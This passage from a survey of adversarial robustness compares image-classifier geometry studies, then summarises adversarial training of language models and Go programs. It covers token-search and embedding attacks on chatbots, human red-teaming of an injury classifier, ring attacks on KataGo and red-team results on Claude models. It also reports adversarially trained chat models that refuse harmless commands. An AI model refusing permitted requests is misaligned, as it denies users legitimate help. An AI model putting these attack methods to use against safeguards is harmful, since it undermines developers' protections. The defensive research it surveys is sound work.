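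The real networks followed the same pattern. The squared distance from a noise image to the manifold was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for those with the lowest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but closely related to the distances from noise images.

However, these distances are much larger than the attacks they are meant to explain. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. In the toy model, such an attack would usually fail even against a full-dimensional ellipsoid, which is about 50 away. For the most robust networks, typical distances are in the hundreds. Yet attacks that can reach only 3 still fool the network of Bartoldson and colleagues on about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly. One reason is that an attack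 succeeds as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, while these distances are to a single class at 90% confidence. Another is that the distances are averages, and some photographs lie closer to a boundary than the average.

The toy model also gives little reason to think that dimension has to fall to 10. Its first term is 2 for a manifold with 3,060 dimensions, 470 for one with 250 and 510 for one with 10. By this formula, the most robust networks already have 92% of the squared distance they would have if their manifolds were as low-dimensional as the photographs. If the model is a good guide, something other than dimension must account for most of their remaining failures.

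### How the search affects the result

The participation ratio also depends on how the search begins. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the measured value is too low when there are few samples. For N images of pure noise with D values each, their formula gives about 1/(1/N + 1/D). A million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at the size of CIFAR-10 images and about 130,800 at the size of ImageNet photographs. These figures are almost the same as those for the undefended networks.

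The match arises because the search starts from noise and, on an undefended network, stops after moving a very short distance, so the final images are still essentially the starting noise. The short distance already shows a striking failure, which is that a tiny change to almost any noise image makes the network classify it as a cat with high confidence. The dimension of the final images adds little to this, and it could have been very different if the search had started from plain grey images.

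An experiment by Salvatore and colleagues with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, fits this explanation. They searched for images that matched descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a meaningless string of letters. The participation ratio was above 135,000 in every case and did not clearly differ between the real descriptions and the meaningless string, so it evidently had little to do with the concept.

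On a robust network, the search has to travel much farther and replaces much of the noise with patterns the network has learned. A longer distance therefore tends to produce a lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues present dimension's links to robust accuracy and to distance as two successful predictions. The second adds less support than it seems to, because the sampling method ties dimension to distance.

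The sample-size error matters little for the other figures. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, which is enough to measure a participation ratio of 10 almost exactly, and a million samples are ample for a ratio of 250.

Dimension is also a poor measure of volume. Halving the width of a set in every direction leaves its participation ratio unchanged, but in 3,072 dimensions it divides the volume by 2^3072, or about 10^925. Networks probably do accept exponentially more images than people do, but this does not follow from the participation ratios alone.

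### The confidence threshold

Undefended networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give them 60% to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes ordinary inputs for an undefended network, but only inputs classified with unusual confidence for a robust one. This difference in confidence alone would make a robust network's manifold smaller and harder to reach.

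Suppose a network splits its probability between two classes and gives one of them 70%. Multiplying all its output scores by three raises this to 93%, which is above the threshold. The network's perceptual manifolds grow, but its answers and its true robust accuracy stay the same. Some of the correlation across the 18 networks may therefore reflect how confident they are. Repeating the measurements after adjusting all the networks to the same typical confidence would show how much.

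Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, avoided a fixed threshold by comparing each network with its own confidence in a starting photograph. Their algorithm begins with, for example, a goose and moves towards a photograph of a dog, choosing steps that keep the network confident in "goose". It usually ends at an image that looks like the dog but that the network still classifies as a goose. (They call this image a blind spot, which is a different use of the term from that of Zhang and colleagues.)

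They then mixed the starting photograph with two such end points in varying proportions. The table shows the share of mixtures for which the network's confidence in the original class fell by less than 0.1.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 51% | 79% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 67% | 43% |

Adversarial training enlarged the confident region for one design and reduced it for the other. The comparison covers only two-dimensional slices, and it is inexact because the end points for robust networks resembled their targets less closely and sometimes kept visible traces of the goose. Still, it is evidence that adversarial training does not always shrink the set of images a network assigns to a class. Training a network to be less sensitive to small changes can also make it less sensitive to larger ones that people would notice.

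### Correlation and cause

The 18 networks differ not only in dimension but also in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both dimension and robustness. The study includes no experiment that lowers the dimension to test whether robust accuracy rises.

An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk, Ganguli and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite relationship for other kinds of robustness. The researchers took random slices through the space of images and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to a chosen class. A slice needs fewer dimensions to hit a target that has more dimensions. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. If slices need d dimensions to have a 50% chance of containing an image assigned to the class, the class region has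 an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d.

For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure. Wider networks and larger training sets raised both dimension and accuracy, while training on randomly shuffled labels lowered the dimension. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image damage. Combining several networks, however, improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

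The 2022 study measured dimension differently and tested random damage instead of attacks, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But together they show that lower dimension does not always make a network better or more robust. For example, more training data raised the dimension in ordinary training, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks that gained robust accuracy from additional data have some of the lowest participation ratios.

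### Photographs as a stand-in for human perception

The comparison figure of 10 describes how photographs of one class vary. People would also recognise the class in drawings, silhouettes and photographs covered in visible noise, which the figure does not cover. Adding noise to every photograph, with as much total variance as the photographs themselves have, would raise the participation ratio from 10 to about 40, though many of the subjects might remain recognisable.

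This correction is too small to close the gap for undefended networks, since even noise with three times the variance of the photographs would raise the ratio only to about 150. It matters more for the most robust networks, whose value of about 250 may be a few times the human figure instead of 25 times. No one has measured the human figure.

### Whether noise images matter

In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted a method from physics that estimates how many states of a system have each possible energy. They replaced energy with a network's output score to estimate how many of all possible images receive each score. On a small test problem, the estimate matched a complete count. For classifiers that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, unrecognisable images greatly outnumbered real digits, even among images with scores typical of real digits. The classifiers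 were small and had only two classes, but the method estimates the number of images directly, without relying on dimension.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker can do. An attacker who wants a stop sign misread has to start from a stop sign, so noise that a network classifies as a speed limit does not help. The network's behaviour close to real images matters more in that case, including its behaviour on the dimmed digits and similar inputs that Zhang and colleagues tested. Noise is a more serious problem where anyone can submit any file, for instance to a filter that searches uploads for banned pictures. An attacker could flood the filter with meaningless images that it confidently flags. A program that rejects unnatural images before they are classified might help, but the attacker could then try to fool that program as well.

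### Whether robust classifiers categorise images as people do

Comparing networks directly with people removes the need to use photographs as a stand-in. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues made this comparison in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The classifiers' robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

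Bartoldson and colleagues had shown people slightly altered test photographs. The new study used an image generator to make pictures on which two classifiers strongly disagreed. For each pair of classifiers and pair of classes, such as "lion" and "race car", a program adjusted the generator's input until one classifier gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Because the generator had been trained on ImageNet, the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of static. The study made three pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008.

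Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, and every picture received ten judgements. On pictures designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only about half the time.

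The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so whenever one matched a participant, the other did not. The average over the four therefore had to be 50%, however good or bad they were. One classifier could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier matched them at least 85% of the time. The actual result of about 50% therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others, but it does not measure how far all of them are from it.

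Networks that played no part in making the pictures provide a better measure of that distance. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 such networks, all robust models from RobustBench. The networks matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, with a range from 60.7% to 73.2%, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. This gap of 14 points is solid evidence that robust networks place the boundaries between classes differently from people. It probably overstates the difference on everyday photographs, because the pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree.

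The study included no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moves a network closer to human judgement or further from it. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that favour adversarial training. Researchers made images that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network.

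Among the 17 additional networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more often. The comparison could have missed a moderate relationship, because a rank correlation across 17 networks has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. All 17 were also robust, with accuracies under AutoAttack between 38.8% and 61.4%.

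## Adversarial training of language models and Go programs

Someone attacking a chatbot can rephrase a request, add text around it or write something entirely new, as long as the model gives an answer that its developer wanted it to withhold. Text has no natural counterpart to the limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, so the threat model is hard to specify. In the board game Go, the rules define exactly which moves an opponent may make, but there are far too many possible games for any training set to cover. In both cases, finding a damaging input usually takes much more computation than it does for an image.

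### Why attacks on text take more computation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing one with another. A search program therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on many of them to find the most damaging. It cannot check every possibility, because adding 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, for example, allows more than 10^89 combinations.

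Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the computation for a widely used search of this kind. Each step computes one gradient, which they count as 3 forward passes, and tests 128 candidate texts, for a total of 131 forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count a PGD step as about 2 forward passes, so a step of the text search takes about 65 times as much computation for a network of the same size.

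Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues write in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that a full search for an adversarial text can take hundreds of thousands of passes through the model. They describe R2D2, also from 2024, as the first method to make chat models more robust to several attacks by training on texts found by search. R2D2 shortens the search to 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. It also stores its adversarial texts and refreshes only some of them at a time. By the published totals, about one training example in eight gets a new search. As with images, stored examples go out of date when the weights change, so reusing them saves computation but weakens the attacks.

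### Attacking the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers directly, using ten gradient steps that each take one forward and one backward pass. They cap the change to each token's embedding at between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length, which supplies the perturbation budget that text lacks. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type them. The method relies on the hope that a model which resists these inputs will also resist damaging texts that people can write.

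The attack on an image looks for any wrong answer, but this one pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. In the version called CAT, training then minimises

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | u)

where x is a harmful request, δ the change to its embeddings, u an ordinary request and p the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first two terms favour the refusal over the harmful answer. The last rewards useful answers, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything. A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

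| | R2D2 (token search) | CAPO (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for one new attack | 2,570 | 20 |
| Training examples processed | 512,000 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 0.55 million |
| Average passes per training example | about 324 | 24 |

Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAPO takes 299 times less computation than R2D2. R2D2 uses about 13 times as many passes per example and processes 22 times as many examples, so more of the reduction comes from CAPO's shorter training run than from its less computationally demanding attack.

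The shorter run did not make the models less robust in the tests. An attack that uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request succeeded 40% of the time against an R2D2 model and 10% of the time against a comparable CAT model. None of the three main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a small model trained with CAPO. But each test used only 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

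One model trained the same way but without attacks gained no robustness, so the benefit came from the attacks. A single attack step worked about as well as ten but did slightly more damage to ordinary performance. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to token searches, but its p-value corresponds to four data points.

### Attacking hidden layers and smaller models

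Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a hidden layer's activations instead of the embeddings. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a full account of its computation in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. One of their classifiers, built on Llama-3.1-8B, judges whether a film review is positive. The attack takes eight steps at an early layer, and each backward pass can stop at that layer.

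| Operation in LAT | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Eight forward passes for the attack | 8 |
| Eight backward passes through 27 of 32 layers | 6.75 |
| Clean text, altered text and one pass to set up the attack | 3 |
| Backward pass for the clean and altered texts | 4 |
| Total | 21.75 |

An ordinary update takes as much computation as 3 forward passes, and a LAT update takes 7.25 times that, much like adversarial training for images. For a text of 512 tokens, a LAT update takes 167 trillion arithmetic operations. He and colleagues compared several methods on the film reviews. The attacks in this table add ten tokens, chosen at random or by a token search, to the end of a review.

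| Training | Clean accuracy | Random attack succeeds | Token search succeeds | Trillion operations per example | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 93% | 97% | – | – |
| R2D2 | 100% | 8% | 58% | 3,750 | 163 |
| CAT | 98% | 1% | 8% | 184.5 | 8.0 |
| LAT | 95% | 0% | 2% | 167.0 | 7.25 |
| LAT with a surrogate | 98% | 5% | 15% | 139.8 | 6.1 |

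The table's comparison is unfair to R2D2, which attacked only 1,000 examples in this experiment and might improve with more. The token search in the test ran for only ten rounds, so a longer search would probably succeed more often against all the methods.

The last row shows the method that He and colleagues propose. It runs the attack on a surrogate, a copy of the model without a quarter of the neurons in some of its components, and applies the result to the full model. It then trains only a small added component, with 0.0066% as many parameters as the model. This takes 16% less computation than LAT on Llama and 30% less on average across three models. Peak memory fell by 57% to 74% in their measurements, which may matter more to someone with a single processor. But on all three models, the token search succeeded more often after this method than after full LAT.

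A surrogate is useful only if it responds to attacks as the full model does. When He and colleagues tested the smaller model Pythia-1.4B, removing the quarter of neurons that affected the loss least raised the success rate of the token search from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, which meant that training had achieved almost nothing. Attackers can use surrogates too. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B without using its weights, and texts optimised on another model worked on 15% of requests.

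Training against attacks on hidden layers, as LAT does, is a poor substitute for training on real adversarial texts when the attacker controls much of the input. In one of the tasks, the attacker adds ten tokens to inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens. On this task, LAT reduced the success rate of the token search against Pythia-1.4B only from 92% to 88%, while R2D2, which trains on real adversarial texts, reduced it to 4%. Searching for such texts during training can therefore be worth the extra computation, because it covers changes that a small budget in a hidden layer leaves out.

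### Requests in an unfamiliar form

Chat models can also learn to recognise the style of the training requests, most of which were commands such as "Tell me" followed by a subject. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands and answer polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. R2D2 refused to tell a story when ordered to but told one when asked politely, and it treated a dangerous request the same way. This resembles the MNIST network that learned to ignore faint pixels, a rule that worked only on black backgrounds.

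Common tests of usefulness had missed the problem because many of them leave out the formatting that marks a text as part of a conversation, and the models refuse less without it. A model can therefore score well on general knowledge and still refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands to test for this, and their models refused far fewer of them than the R2D2 model did.

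The training set can include rephrased requests. MixAT, a method from 2025, combines them with embedding attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) report in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the gains in robustness complement each other, but that the models often become less useful.

A model can also become more resistant to one form of attack and less resistant to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training by reinforcement learning. With the extra training, the success rate of attacks that rewrite the request fell from 98% to 75%, but that of the token search rose from 36% to 67%. Ready-made disguises worked almost as often as before, falling from 86% to 83%. The comparison concerns safety training in general, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial training,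 but it shows that testing with a single attack can give the wrong impression of whether a chat model has become more robust.

Published results for language models may be even less reliable than those for images. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported almost no failures. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on image defences, most of the drops in measured robustness were much smaller.

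### Transfer between attacks on text

People often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which makes the success of an attack hard to measure. Tamber and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models that score texts. One such model, a reranker, orders search results by relevance. An attack on it succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first after being edited, or if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises that passage's score.

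The table gives the average number of edits needed for three kinds of attack, counting a failed attack as the maximum of 512. A higher number means a more robust model. The last column gives a success rate, so a lower number is better there.

| Training on | Typing errors and similar edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Added sentence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
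| Typing errors and similar edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embedding changes | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Added text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training against one kind of small edit also helped against the other two kinds, but not against added sentences. Training on added text almost eliminated the weakness to added sentences but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with small edits. Training on embedding changes, the substitute that takes less compute in chat models, gave only modest protection here. Combining the methods came close to the best result in every column except gradient-guided swaps, much as combined training did for different kinds of change to images.

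Transfer also depends on what the model does. Tamber and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. Training the reward model on added text raised the number of typing errors needed from 98 to 163 and the number of token swaps from 94 to 142.

The combined training raised the reranker's ordinary performance from 61.5 to 62.4 on a standard measure of search quality. This is better than the usual result for images, but the training was also mild. Tamber and colleagues chose its strength to minimize loss on unaltered text. The training made attacks harder, but attackers allowed 512 edits, enough to rewrite much of a passage, still succeeded at least 80% of the time with each kind of small edit.

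Making an attacker work harder can still be useful, especially for a reward model. A chatbot in training in effect attacks the reward model, because it learns to produce whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a robust one. An automated judge preferred the answers from the chatbot trained with the robust model 46.3% of the time and the other chatbot's answers 42.6% of the time. The rest were ties.

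### A classifier trained on failures that people found

Before automated attacks on language models became common, researchers at Redwood Research had people look for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system to continue stories without injuring any characters. One language model writes the next sentence, and a classifier rejects it if it seems to describe an injury. The worst failure is for the classifier to accept a sentence that describes an injury.

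Contractors attacked the classifier in stages, and the researchers retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote texts that described an injury but received a low injury score, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. A language model paraphrased those texts, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904 more.

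At every stage, the researchers removed one ordinary example for each adversarial example they added, so the training set stayed the same size and any improvement had to come from its content. Producing the adversarial examples was slow. Other contractors confirmed an injury in 62% of the examples from the third stage, or about 3,000. Fooling the original classifier with the tool took 13 minutes on average, and at that rate these examples alone would have taken about 660 hours.

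Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The improvement without the tool is less certain, because the 44-minute estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Most texts that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so its failures were more often old weaknesses that training had not fixed than new ones that training had created.

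On ordinary stories, each version of the classifier missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injuries, so adversarial training did no visible harm. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a benefit either. Differences between the versions appeared only under attack.

A contractor could still find about two failures an hour, and the contractors were not the strongest possible attackers. Many of their late examples were borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death. When the researchers attacked the classifier with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries that it missed. The doubling therefore measures protection against people who attack in roughly the same way as those who supplied the training data. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and a larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

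### Go programs trained against winning attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested adversarial training harder by training new attackers after each defence. Go seems a favourable case for adversarial training because the best programs play far better than any person and the winner is always clear. But earlier researchers had trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, even though the attacker loses to amateurs. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe.

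KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The original attacker stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query the program's network but not see its weights. They also built their own defence over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat the program, and the program then learned to beat that attacker.

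The table shows the new attackers' results, with the original attack in the first row for comparison. The search column gives the number of steps, called visits, that the program's search takes before each move. With 512 visits, KataGo already plays at a superhuman level. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computation used to train the program.

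| Defence | Program's search | Attack | Attacker wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | Original ring | 97% | 10% |
| Positions, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| Positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | New ring | 65% | 13% |
| Positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | New ring | 27% | 13% |
| Positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | New ring | 75% | 9% |
| Positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | New ring | 56% | 9% |
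| Nine rounds | 512 | Separately trained ring | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring from the last round | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring from the last round | 42% | 26% |

The defences gave partial protection. New attackers won less often than the original one had against the undefended program, and some won often only when the program searched very little. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But every defended program still lost a large share of its games to at least one attacker that took far less computation to train than the program did.

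Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or a different group inside. They look much alike to a person, and an amateur who recognises the trap can escape it almost every time. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer explained why the program does not generalise in the same way. Ring positions vary in many features, which can occur in almost any combination, and they rarely arise when the program plays against itself. The program therefore learns the ones in its training data but remains weak in many others, and each new attacker finds one or two of those. This is Zhang and colleagues' blind-spot argument applied to board positions, and the evidence for it is stronger here because new attackers kept finding weaknesses of the same kind.

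The "gift" attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position and doesn't involve rings. The rule matters so rarely that the program seems to have learned to ignore it. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a transformer, a different network design, to check whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. A new attacker beat that program in 78% of games, again with a ring.

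The nine-round defence took a lot of computation, and searching for attacks used 18 times as much as training the program to resist them. For images, the ratio is about ten with a ten-step attack. The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The rules of Go don't require a trade-off between skill and robustness, so the weaker play is probably due to the training method or the amount of training.

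These results prove that the defended programs have exploitable weaknesses, but not that an ordinary opponent would find them. The attackers found them by playing huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of the program. Once an attack is known, however, others can use it without that effort, as a human expert did when reproducing several of the attacks by hand.

### Filters, access limits and updates

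Besides training a robust network, the operator of an online service can make its classifier stricter. In the story experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier to reject a sentence at the slightest sign of injury. It then also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers rated the stories almost as highly as before because the system could write another sentence. A spam filter doesn't have this option because it cannot replace a legitimate message that it blocks.

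An operator can also limit how often each user can query the model, which would slow attacks like those on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest going further and updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They found that resisting any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding it, so quick updates might keep pace with attackers.

Slower updates did not keep up with attacks in experiments by Tseng and colleagues. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training data. The researchers then adapted an older attacker to the May 2024 version, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The adaptation took about 290 processor-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train that version.

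Updates made for other reasons can also reduce robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the chat model Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. Fixed disguises worked on 50% of harmful requests after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after the next and 90% after the last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises almost never worked on these Claude models, but that adaptive attacks worked more often, and that their success rate rose after a minor update.
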